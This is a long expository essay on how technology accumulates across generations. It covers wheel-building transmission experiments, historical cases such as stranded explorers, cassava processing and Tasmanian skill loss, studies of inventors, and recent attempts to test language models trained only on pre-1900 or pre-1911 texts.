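In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved about as fast as they had without theories, and understanding barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, six got both, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who inherited a correct theory about inertia understood inertia better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. They mostly tried balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced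 ones performed. A textbook that explains only half of a problem correctly may have the same effect.

The students avoided many bad designs from the start, and tended to put extra weight where it would help the wheel accelerate. Their understanding did not increase, but a constant level of understanding may still have contributed much to the wheel's improvement, so the result does not show that technology can improve without any understanding.

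Outside the laboratory, Hadza hunters in Tanzania also make sophisticated bows without fully understanding how they work, according to interviews discussed in *Cultural evolution* (2021).

### Osiurak's reply

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, believes that cumulative technology depends heavily on *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out, mostly without words, how physical objects behave and to apply that understanding to new situations. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recalls that when he saw the title of Derex's paper, his group was writing an article that argued for nearly the opposite view.

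A few weeks later the group noticed that the understanding test offered the answer "no difference", which was never correct. People who expect each answer to be right equally often might choose it about a third of the time, whatever they know. Someone who understood the wheel perfectly would then score only 6.7 out of 10, and someone who guessed would score 3.3. That narrow range would make an improvement harder to detect, though a large one would still be partly visible.

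Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. People who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better, while the control group understood it less well. The journal published the 177-page exchange with reviewers alongside the paper.

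The difficulty is that understanding could have risen because the wheels improved. Later participants inherited better wheels, and so they saw more useful examples.

A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), gave people partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Over the generations, wheel speed and understanding rose again, and the designs became more alike. If people had copied blindly, one might expect the poor information to make the chains' designs diverge, so the researchers credit reasoning with filling the gaps. But people in all the chains also tested their wheels on the same kind of track, which would lead them towards the same good designs even without much reasoning.

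Osiurak and two colleagues also argue, in *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, that people need some causal understanding even to copy how someone uses a tool. This seems plausible for unfamiliar tools. Brain scans are consistent with it. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* reports activity in brain areas linked to technical reasoning when people merely watch. However, this activity does not show that people need those areas to copy.

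A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), tried to find out why the Lille and Lyon findings differed. For *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they ran 18 chains of five people in Gothenburg. They used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille and also scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. The researchers concluded that building wheels had not trained people to compare pictures of them, so the original test was a poor measure of what participants had learned.

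This weakens Derex's result, but the theory scores are themselves an imperfect measure of understanding. Each participant could read the previous person's theory, and repeating a good theory takes less understanding than devising one. Scores also fell in the fifth generation, whose members knew nobody would read their theories, so motivation affected the scores too.

### Taking the wheel away

The researchers in all three cities asked whether understanding rose along with speed. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex instead varied whether reasoning could help. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, with 30 chains of five people in each condition.

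Some participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others controlled the same wheel without knowing it, and saw only four sliders and their payment, up to 40 pence a try. For the rest, a computer had shuffled the payments among the 20,736 settings. Within a chain, a setting always paid the same amount, but nobody could predict that amount from what other settings paid.

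| What people saw | Could they predict payments from a pattern? | Rise in pay per generation, experiment 1 | Rise in pay per generation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rolling wheel | Yes | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Four sliders | Yes | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Four sliders | No | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

Pay rose even when there was nothing to understand, because people kept settings that happened to pay well. This is the clearest evidence that copying and selection alone can produce improvement.

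A pattern still helped a great deal. In the first experiment, people who saw only sliders earned about 11 pence more per try when there was a pattern. Some of this gain was luck, because many people began by setting all four sliders equally far out, and the real wheel always rolls with such settings. For the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy and paying people for slow wheels. The pattern then added 3.9 pence, about as much as the chains without a pattern gained over four handovers from one person to the next.

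Even that may exaggerate the contribution of reasoning, because shuffling the payments also stops a simpler method from working. Someone can move one slider slightly and keep the change if the pay goes up. This can bring progress without any understanding of how the settings affect pay, but only if similar settings pay similar amounts.

People who could see the wheel earned no more than people who saw only sliders. Those who saw the wheel started with more sensible designs, but the others soon found the same ones. This counts against Osiurak's view that a special ability to reason about physical objects drives improvement. A general ability to spot patterns would explain the result well.

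The pattern also became less useful as designs improved. In the second experiment, the slowest wheels that still rolled were close in design to wheels that didn't roll at all and earned nothing. Later participants often did worse on their early tries than the people they had inherited from, because they knew roughly which direction to change the design but not how far they could go before the wheel stopped rolling.

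### Passing on rules and reasons

Engineers inherit rules of thumb as well as finished designs. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, compared passing on a solution with passing on a rule of thumb. Each of 400 people had ten tries at assigning eight hotel guests to eight rooms, without knowing which rooms and neighbours the guests preferred. There are 40,320 possible arrangements. The next person inherited either a complete arrangement or a rule that two particular guests must be neighbours.

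People who inherited an arrangement scored 18% more in total than people who inherited nothing, and people who inherited a rule scored 16% more. But those with a rule tried a wider variety of arrangements, and by the last try the two groups did not differ reliably. The rules became more accurate over the three generations, whereas people who inherited arrangements did not get better at stating correct rules. So inherited knowledge does not always narrow the search the way it did with the wheel. However, the experimenters had chosen the form of the rule in advance, which gave participants a large hint about what to look for, and nobody found the best arrangement.

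The kind of knowledge worth passing on also depends on how much the world changes. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) describes a fishing game in which 1,093 people, spread over six generations, chose bait and left advice for the next generation. People could not reliably tell which fish were valuable, but the experimenters were more likely to pass on the advice of those who had chosen well. In half the groups, each bait kept catching the same fish. By the end, 96% of the messages in those groups mentioned bait and only 24% mentioned fish. In the other groups, the fish that each bait caught changed every generation, and 79% of the final messages mentioned fish, so that readers knew what to aim for. Most of those messages also mentioned bait, usually to explain what it caught, but this information was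 often out of date. Only the groups in which each bait kept catching the same fish improved over time.

The experimenters supplied the useful advice in the first generation, so the game shows which knowledge survives, not how people discover it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without its reasons struggle when circumstances change, and the game is consistent with that. The F-1's engineers had this problem when they enlarged a familiar kind of engine and the old injector designs stopped working.

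### How much is a wheel like a rocket?

Like the participants in the wheel experiment, Rocketdyne's engineers improved the F-1 by testing variations and keeping the better ones, and they finished without fully understanding why it worked. By contrast, people worked out most of the advantages of Kalman's filter and lunar orbit rendezvous on paper.

Finding a good wheel by luck is much easier than finding a good engine. A chain of five people had 25 tries. If they had picked designs at random, they would have had a 64% chance of trying at least one of the best 4%. If only one design in a million were good, the chance of finding one would have been about 1 in 40,000. An engine with 50 features and 12 options for each would have about 10⁵⁴ possible designs, most of which would not work.

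Failure also has smaller consequences in the wheel experiments than in rocket engine development. A volunteer whose wheel doesn't roll loses some pay and about a minute, whereas combustion instability could destroy an F-1. A theory that rules out bad designs in advance is worth much more when each test is expensive. Rocketdyne could not have afforded to test designs at random, and even a rough theory helped it choose which ones to test. The wheel experiments therefore probably understate the value of understanding.

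They probably also understate the value of inheritance, because one person could find an excellent wheel in an afternoon, while nobody could develop a Moon rocket alone in a lifetime. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, which reports a tournament between strategies for copying and improving, adds that when a technology is highly refined, individuals rarely come up with anything as good as the existing version, so copying works better than tinkering.

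Participants in the wheel experiment also can't invent anything, because they can only move four weights. They can't do anything comparable to what Goddard did when he borrowed a nozzle from steam turbines for his rockets. Högberg and colleagues point out that an experiment cannot test for invention if it doesn't allow any. Saral and colleagues call for tasks in which people create new technologies by combining ideas or finding new uses for old ones.

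An AI with an accurate simulator is in much the same position as the people with the wheel. It can easily try designs, keep the good ones and end up with some far better than any in its training data, even if it understands little. Without a simulator, it would depend much more on how well it could predict test results from what it had read. We learn little about that from the wheel experiment, because the people in it who inherited a theory got only a sentence or two from a stranger who had made five wheels, while Newton's laws had been tested for nearly three centuries by the time of Apollo. But the Lille students with a background in physics or engineering scored no better than the others on the understanding test, so having studied the right subject does not ensure that someone will apply it.

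The six Lille students who inherited a theory covering both inertia and the centre of mass were perhaps the participants most like an engineer with a good textbook. They mostly built compact wheels with a little extra weight at the top and right, which was the correct kind of design, but six people are too few to show how much a correct theory helps.

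## Evidence from isolated societies and from inventors

The volunteers in Lille had one afternoon, an artificial task and little to lose. In some harsher historical cases, able people had to live somewhere without the knowledge that the local people had inherited.

### Stranded explorers

In 1854 a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. They were experienced frontiersmen, but once their fishhook broke they caught no fish, and they failed to make the hooks, spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. Monkeys with much smaller brains were thriving in the same forest, but the men poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides found the rest.

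Henrich's book collects such cases. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) says the explorers usually starved "in the middle of endless plenty". The best known are Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills, who led the first European party to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, they and John King got back to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. They found a month's supplies, and later tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, which the Yandruwandha removed when they prepared it. The museum says that Burke and Wills ate it raw, while State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says that the party copied the Yandruwandha's nardoo cakes but didn't know to soak the seed.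 In both accounts, they failed to remove the enzyme. Burke and Wills died at the end of June. King found the Yandruwandha, who took him in, and he was still alive when a relief party arrived in September.

King may have survived on the Yandruwandha's food without learning much of what they knew, since by his own account they "gave me plenty to eat". This weakens the comparison between how badly he did without them and how well he did with them in the same place, which otherwise resembles a controlled experiment. Burke had no experience of exploration. All three men were exhausted before they tried nardoo, and starving people can't run careful trials on their food.

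People also tend to retell the disasters. Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor who probably inspired *Robinson Crusoe*, survived alone on a Pacific island from 1704 to 1709, though he had a gun, a hatchet and a knife, and he ate goats and turnips that earlier sailors had left there.

These cases are good evidence that a clever newcomer can't reconstruct local knowledge in a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about what people can do with more time, because the ancestors of the Cuna and the Yandruwandha were once newcomers too.

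### Cassava

Henrich also argues that people can depend on a technique without understanding it. His main example is cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

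In the chapter reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich imagines a mother who only boils her cassava, dropping the steps that seem unnecessary. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so her shorter method appears to work. Years later her family develops goitres or paralysed legs, and she has no obvious reason to blame the cassava. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement.

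In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin accept that the technique would be hard for one person to invent, but doubt that people follow it on faith. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich had used, whether the last steps affect the taste. Dufour replied that the delay gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer, and that it is "costly in time, but not effort". A cook can therefore have a good reason to wait without knowing about cyanide. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

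The same objection applies to another of Henrich's examples. Cooks in the Americas traditionally added wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why, people said it was just their custom. But ash and lime also make maize flour hold together as dough. Europeans took the crop home without the technique, and a Spanish doctor described pellagra in 1735. Poverty confounds this comparison, since the disease mainly struck people who could afford little except maize. Even so, scientists took until 1937 to identify niacin as the cure for a disease that cooks in the Americas had long been preventing.

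We also don't know how much of the Tukanoans' good health comes from their technique. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* found that the standard local method in Congo made cassava safe after four days. People there still had high levels of a cyanide by-product in their urine, perhaps because they took shortcuts at home. A poor diet also makes it harder for the body to dispose of cyanide, so the Tukanoans may be healthier partly because they eat better. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, raises the possibility that they have evolved some resistance.

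A person who looks for the cause of cassava poisoning can find it. A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Africa in 1981 and traced it to unprocessed cassava. After a terrible harvest, farmers had sold all their processed cassava at record prices, come home hungry and eaten roots straight from the field. However, Rosling had the inherited methods of medicine to help him.

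### Lost skills in Tasmania

If societies depend on inherited skills, they should be able to lose them. People were burning forests in Tasmania 41,600 years ago, according to Scimex's *The first Australians used fire to help populate Tasmania 41,000 years ago*. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that the Tasmanians lost complex skills because too few people were left to learn from one another.

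In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and a few turn out better than the original. With N learners,

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The logarithm appears because people copy the best person in the group, who in a group of N is about β × ln N above the average. A larger group therefore has a better person to copy. Skill improves only if this advantage exceeds the usual copying loss, which requires N to be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The 0.577 appears because Henrich uses a lopsided distribution, whose average is higher than its most common value.

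Suppose that isolation cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 800. The second figure is Henrich's estimate for Tasmania at the time of European contact, when about 4,000 people lived there. With β set to 1, the model gives:

| Skill | α | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
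| Hard to copy | 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

The easy skill keeps improving after isolation, though more slowly, but the hard one declines. Henrich thinks the archaeological record shows this pattern. At one site, Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and after that the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools meanwhile became slightly finer.

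A cold climate can't easily explain the simple toolkit. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived further from the equator and also hunted seals and birds. They made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools, and they had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

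Other researchers reject both the history and the model. Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argues that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for what they did, and that people more often lose skills because they change how they get their food. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), write that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making a bone point meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which was easier than making the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters they continued to produce. If so, they dropped an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what Henrich predicted. Henrich called the same canoes crude and relied on a longer list of lost or missing technologies, but he conceded that the Tasmanians may never have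 had some of them.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person, since children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. This objection is weaker, because Henrich's paper had already shown that if people copy the best person only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The link with population disappears only if people never copy others for their skill. But Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can respond to a loss of skill by practising more, which the model leaves out.

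The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Four of the others linked tool complexity only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

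Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that those studies counted only the members of one group, while the theory is about everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulate the effect of such contact in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*. In their simulation, an isolated group of 200 people has about 40 tools. With a neighbouring group of 400, and on average less than one migrant every hundred time steps, it has about 135. Archaeologists could hardly detect contact that rare. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because unseen contact could explain away almost any failed prediction.

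Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little depends on this one example. The evidence does seem too uncertain to rely on heavily. The model would also work differently for AI. A copy of a program is exact, so α and β are both zero. A small group of AIs therefore wouldn't lose skills through copying errors, but it wouldn't benefit from lucky errors either and would have to improve in some other way.

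### Farming and writing

If people could only preserve and slightly improve what they inherited, it would be surprising to find widely separated societies inventing the same major things. They did so with farming. Larson and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, counted at least 11 regions where people independently began to domesticate plants or animals. Writing has fewer separate origins. Most scholars accept Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours), and many add Egypt, although Egyptians may have heard of the Mesopotamian system. Approximate dates are:

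| Region | First farming | First writing |
|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia and its neighbours | 9500 BC | 3300 BC |
| China | 8000 BC | 1250 BC |
| Mesoamerica | 8000 BC | 500 BC or somewhat earlier |
| New Guinea | 5000 BC | None |
| Eastern North America | 3000 BC | None |

People on Easter Island may also have invented writing independently. In 2024 researchers dated the wood of one tablet in the island's undeciphered script, rongorongo, to the fifteenth or early sixteenth century, long before Europeans arrived. However, the wood could already have been old when someone carved the text.

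Nobody from Mesopotamia can have taught people in Mexico to farm maize, so people in both places must have been able to work out how to farm. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for almost 290,000 years before anyone is known to have farmed on a large scale, and then people in many regions started within several thousand years of each other. An ability that stayed constant can't explain that timing. The climate probably explains part of it, because the last ice age had just ended, the weather became warmer and steadier, and plants had more carbon dioxide. Populations had also grown, and foragers had learned a great deal about wild plants. Most later farmers inherited the practice. *Celebrating the 150th anniversary of the Descent of Man* describes modelling by Vilela and colleagues that is consistent with farming spreading from its original centres into regions with similar climates.

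Writing took several thousand years longer, even in the places that invented it. Mesopotamian writing grew out of the accounts of temples and cities, which foragers had no need to keep. Writing was easier to invent once people knew it existed. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read any language, saw that white settlers communicated through marks on paper. In 1821, after about twelve years of work, he completed a system for writing Cherokee with 86 characters, each standing for a syllable. He borrowed the idea of writing and some letter shapes, but had to work out for himself how to divide his language into syllables.

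### A sign language in Nicaragua

Before the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived among hearing relatives and had little contact with one another. They communicated with home signs, simple systems of gestures that differed from family to family. In 1977 a special school opened in Managua, and within a few years that school and a vocational school had brought together hundreds of deaf children and teenagers. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children developed their own sign language in the playground and on the school buses.

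Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, examined how Nicaraguan Sign Language changed. They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three generations of pupils, and asked them to retell it. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a street. Nicaraguans who could hear described this with a single gesture for both rolling and going down, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. Younger signers usually made a separate sign for each. Separate signs can be combined in new ways, as words can. The younger children had therefore built a more systematic language than the one they saw older pupils use.

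This is one of the clearest cases of learners going beyond their training data. But a deaf child alone with a hearing family doesn't produce a full language, and the first pupils never caught up with the later ones, so the language needed a community and successive generations. Humans had also been using language for at least tens of thousands of years, so selection may have prepared children's brains to create a language. If so, Nicaraguan Sign Language is weak evidence of general learning ability. The inventions of farming and writing are better evidence, because nobody evolved to do either.

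### Have brains stayed the same?

Comparing a forager of 50,000 BC with an Apollo engineer requires assuming that they had about the same brain. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, tested part of this assumption by scanning the inside of fossil skulls. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains as large as ours but longer and flatter. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and came within today's range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, a period that includes 50,000 BC.

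A skull shows the outline of a brain but almost nothing about how it worked. The change in skull shape may not have started in the brain. In 2022 Zollikofer and colleagues reported that children who lived in Ethiopia 160,000 years ago had braincases shaped much like those of children today, while the adults' braincases differed from those of adults today. The brain is almost fully grown long before the face is, so the researchers suggest that those adults had longer skulls because their faces were bigger, not because their brains were different.

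Akbari, Reich and colleagues (2024) looked for more recent genetic change by comparing DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with that of people today. They found signs of selection at 347 places in the genome. Genetic variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling also became more common, apparently through selection.

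This doesn't show that ancient people were less intelligent. Researchers find such variants by comparing living people, mostly of European descent, who grew up with schools and tests. Some of the variants may affect health or patience, or may just be common in families that can afford more education. Nobody can test whether they had the same effects in Bronze Age farmers. The study also covers only one part of the world.

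Even if the genetic change was real, it was too slow to explain modern technology, because only six or seven generations separate Moore's treatise on rockets from Apollo. Kong and colleagues (2017) found that in Iceland the genetic variants associated with more schooling became slightly less common among people born between 1910 and 1990. Scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries over much of the twentieth century, so better schooling, nutrition and health must have raised them. Ability can therefore depend on what a society has learned.

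Farming also offers evidence about whether human ability changed before 14,000 years ago. The ancestors of the first farmers in New Guinea and Mesopotamia separated roughly 50,000 years ago and had very little contact afterwards. Either both groups later evolved the ability to farm separately, or their common ancestors already had it. The second explanation is simpler, and it suggests that a forager of 50,000 BC could have learned to farm, and perhaps to build rockets. The assumption that earlier people had brains equal to ours is therefore close to certain for the past few centuries and reasonable, though unproven, for the past 50,000 years.

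It is much less reasonable for the preceding two million years, during which brains grew enormously. Heath's *Harari vs. Henrich* contrasts two accounts of that period. In the traditional one, intelligence came first and led to language, then cooperation, and finally culture. Henrich reverses the order, with imitation and culture first and intelligence last. Heath prefers Henrich's version, partly because a large brain uses a lot of energy and early foragers had little obvious use for one, but he warns that none of this is settled.

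### Inventions with several inventors

Because human brains have stayed roughly the same, the timing of inventions should depend mostly on the knowledge available. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued this in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including sunspots, logarithms, oxygen and the telegraph. The rocket equation was also derived independently more than once. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that a large population always includes some very able people, so if an invention didn't appear in an earlier century, the knowledge it required must have been missing.

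The list does not show that inventions were inevitable once that knowledge existed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average,

- 368 apples attract no one,
- 368 attract one person, and
- 264 attract two or more.

So chance alone produces hundreds of multiple discoveries and leaves over a third of the apples unpicked. Ogburn and Thomas could list only what people had found. Ideas that were within reach but that everyone missed left no record, at least until somebody found them much later.

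The number of people searching also matters. If two thousand people reached for the same apples, only about 135 apples would go unpicked. Population growth could therefore speed up invention even if ability and existing knowledge stayed the same. Some pairs on such a list were not fully independent, because inventors wrote to one another and read the same journals.

### Who becomes an inventor?

The Finnish army gives nearly all young men a reasoning test when they begin their military service. Aghion and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the results to patents and to the incomes and education of the men's parents. Men with higher scores were much more likely to become inventors. A high score had almost five times as large a direct effect as having a high-income parent. Test scores also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

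Sons of richer parents were also more likely to invent, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the parents' education and the son's test score. Brothers share much of their upbringing, so the researchers also compared brothers close in age, and the one with the higher score was still more likely to invent. This is good evidence that ability matters. However, the test scores don't measure inborn ability, because the men took the test at around twenty, after more than a decade of school. A patent is also only a rough sign of an important invention.

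Family background seems to count for more in the United States. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* that children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up in places with many inventors in one field, such as medical devices, were more likely to invent in that same field. General ability wouldn't make someone favour medical devices over computers, so the children must have picked up particular knowledge, contacts or interests.

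Education can have a large effect on invention even when people's ability is about the same. Toivanen and Väänänen, in *Education and Invention* (2016), studied Finland's new technical universities, which gave some young people a chance to study engineering near home. They estimated that three new universities increased Finnish inventors' US patents by 20%.

These findings are compatible with those of Ogburn and Thomas, because they answer different questions. Aghion and colleagues compared men who lived in one country at nearly the same time and could draw on much the same science. Such a comparison can show the effect of differences in ability, but not the effect of knowledge that all the men shared. Suppose that in every generation the most able tenth of people are five times as likely to invent as everyone else. A study of Finns born in 1850 and another of Finns born in 1960 would then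 find the same effect of ability. But the second group could help design mobile phones, and nobody in the first group could, whatever their score. Ability can therefore predict who invents even though accumulated knowledge limits what anyone can invent. The same would hold for AI models trained on the same text.

### More to learn

Accumulated knowledge also has a drawback, because each generation has to learn it before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he used American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century to show that inventors' age at first invention was rising by around seven months a decade. Inventors were also specialising more and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and other famous inventors,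 and estimated that they began making major contributions at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

Jones adjusted for the ageing of the population, which by itself would make the average inventor older. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Universities may demand longer training because more people compete for jobs, and older scientists may control more of the money. Inventors in fields with more to learn specialised more and worked in larger teams, as Jones expected, but they were hardly any older at their first invention than inventors in other fields, which doesn't fit his theory neatly.

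An AI might largely escape this burden. A large language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and that text covers both chemistry and metallurgy. If people miss ideas because nobody has time to master two fields, such a model should find some of them without new data. Its wide training will help much less if the remaining ideas are simply harder to find or need new measurements.

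People can also escape the burden when a new theory makes much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Jones and Weinberg (2011) found that prizewinning physicists did their best work at younger ages while quantum mechanics was new, and that those aged 30 or younger produced nearly a third of it in the early 1920s. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out the first version of the theory in 1925. It used a strange rule for multiplying tables of numbers, in which the order of multiplication matters. Heisenberg had never studied matrices and had reinvented the rule himself, but his older colleague Max Born recognised it as matrix multiplication, which mathematicians had known since the 1850s. Born's knowledge of matrices helped the two of them and Pascual Jordan turn the idea into a full theory within months.

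## AI models trained only on old texts

A *historical-cutoff model* is a language model trained on nothing written after a chosen year. Developers can use one to test whether it works out what people discovered next. Historians cannot run a similar test by repeating the 1920s without Heisenberg to see who else would have found quantum mechanics.

### Hassabis's test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a test for general AI. The test is to train a language model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the proposal and the attempts that followed. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which the model's knowledge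 stops in 1901 and it has to discover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. *The Einstein Test*, by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), also proposes judging AI by whether it can rediscover known breakthroughs.

Current models are trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so if one writes out a derivation, nobody can tell whether it reasoned or remembered. A model trained only on texts up to 1911 has no derivation to remember. Asking it to derive the theory also has an advantage over giving it an unsolved problem, because the examiner knows that a solution exists and that a person found it with the knowledge of the time.

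The cutoff year strongly affects how hard the test is. Einstein had his main physical idea about gravity in 1907 and had published it twice by the end of 1911. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print by then. A model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore start with most of the ingredients of general relativity and have to combine them, which took Einstein four more years and the help of a mathematician, Marcel Grossmann. A 1906 cutoff would be a much harder test. The language of the texts matters too, because the important papers were mostly in German or French and a training set of English books might not include them.

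A model could also reason well and still arrive at the wrong theory. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's. It got Mercury's orbit wrong and implied that gravity does not bend light, but nobody measured the bending until 1919. A model that produced Nordström's theory from the physics of 1911 would have done something impressive and would deserve some credit.

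### A model that stops at 1900

Several people built historical-cutoff models in 2026. The one closest to Hassabis's test is Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it further on physics texts and examples of physics questions and answers. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics.

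One of these observations is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, bright red light should do this at least as well as dim violet light. For many metals, though, dim violet light works at once and red light never does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency:

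energy left for the electron = h × frequency − energy needed to escape

where h is a constant that Max Planck had introduced five years earlier. An electron needs about 2.3 units of energy (electronvolts) to escape from sodium. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, so the electron leaves with 0.8. A packet of red light carries only 1.8, and making the light brighter just supplies more packets that are each too weak.

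When Hla described the effect to the model, it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea, but the model did not develop it. Most of its answers failed, and according to Zhang Jiaxin it was usually imitating the wording of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related. Even the good answer may have come partly from its training texts, because Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, even if only to reject it. Einstein's new step was to connect the energy of a packet of light to its colour, which gave physicists a relationship they could measure.

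The model card gives a score of 0.58 on Hla's physics problems, without explaining what the number means, and reports that a later version did better. The 0.58 was the peak score during that stage of training, and the best score from many tested versions of a model is partly luck.

The training also gave the model a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 did not know which of their unexplained results would overturn accepted theory and which were errors, whereas Hla's model received a short list of the ones that mattered. For general relativity, Hla also supplied the thought experiment about a lift that Einstein had worked from. The rewards may have helped too. Modern knowledge probably influences which explanations of the photoelectric effect earn higher rewards, so it can reach the model even if the training data contains no modern text.

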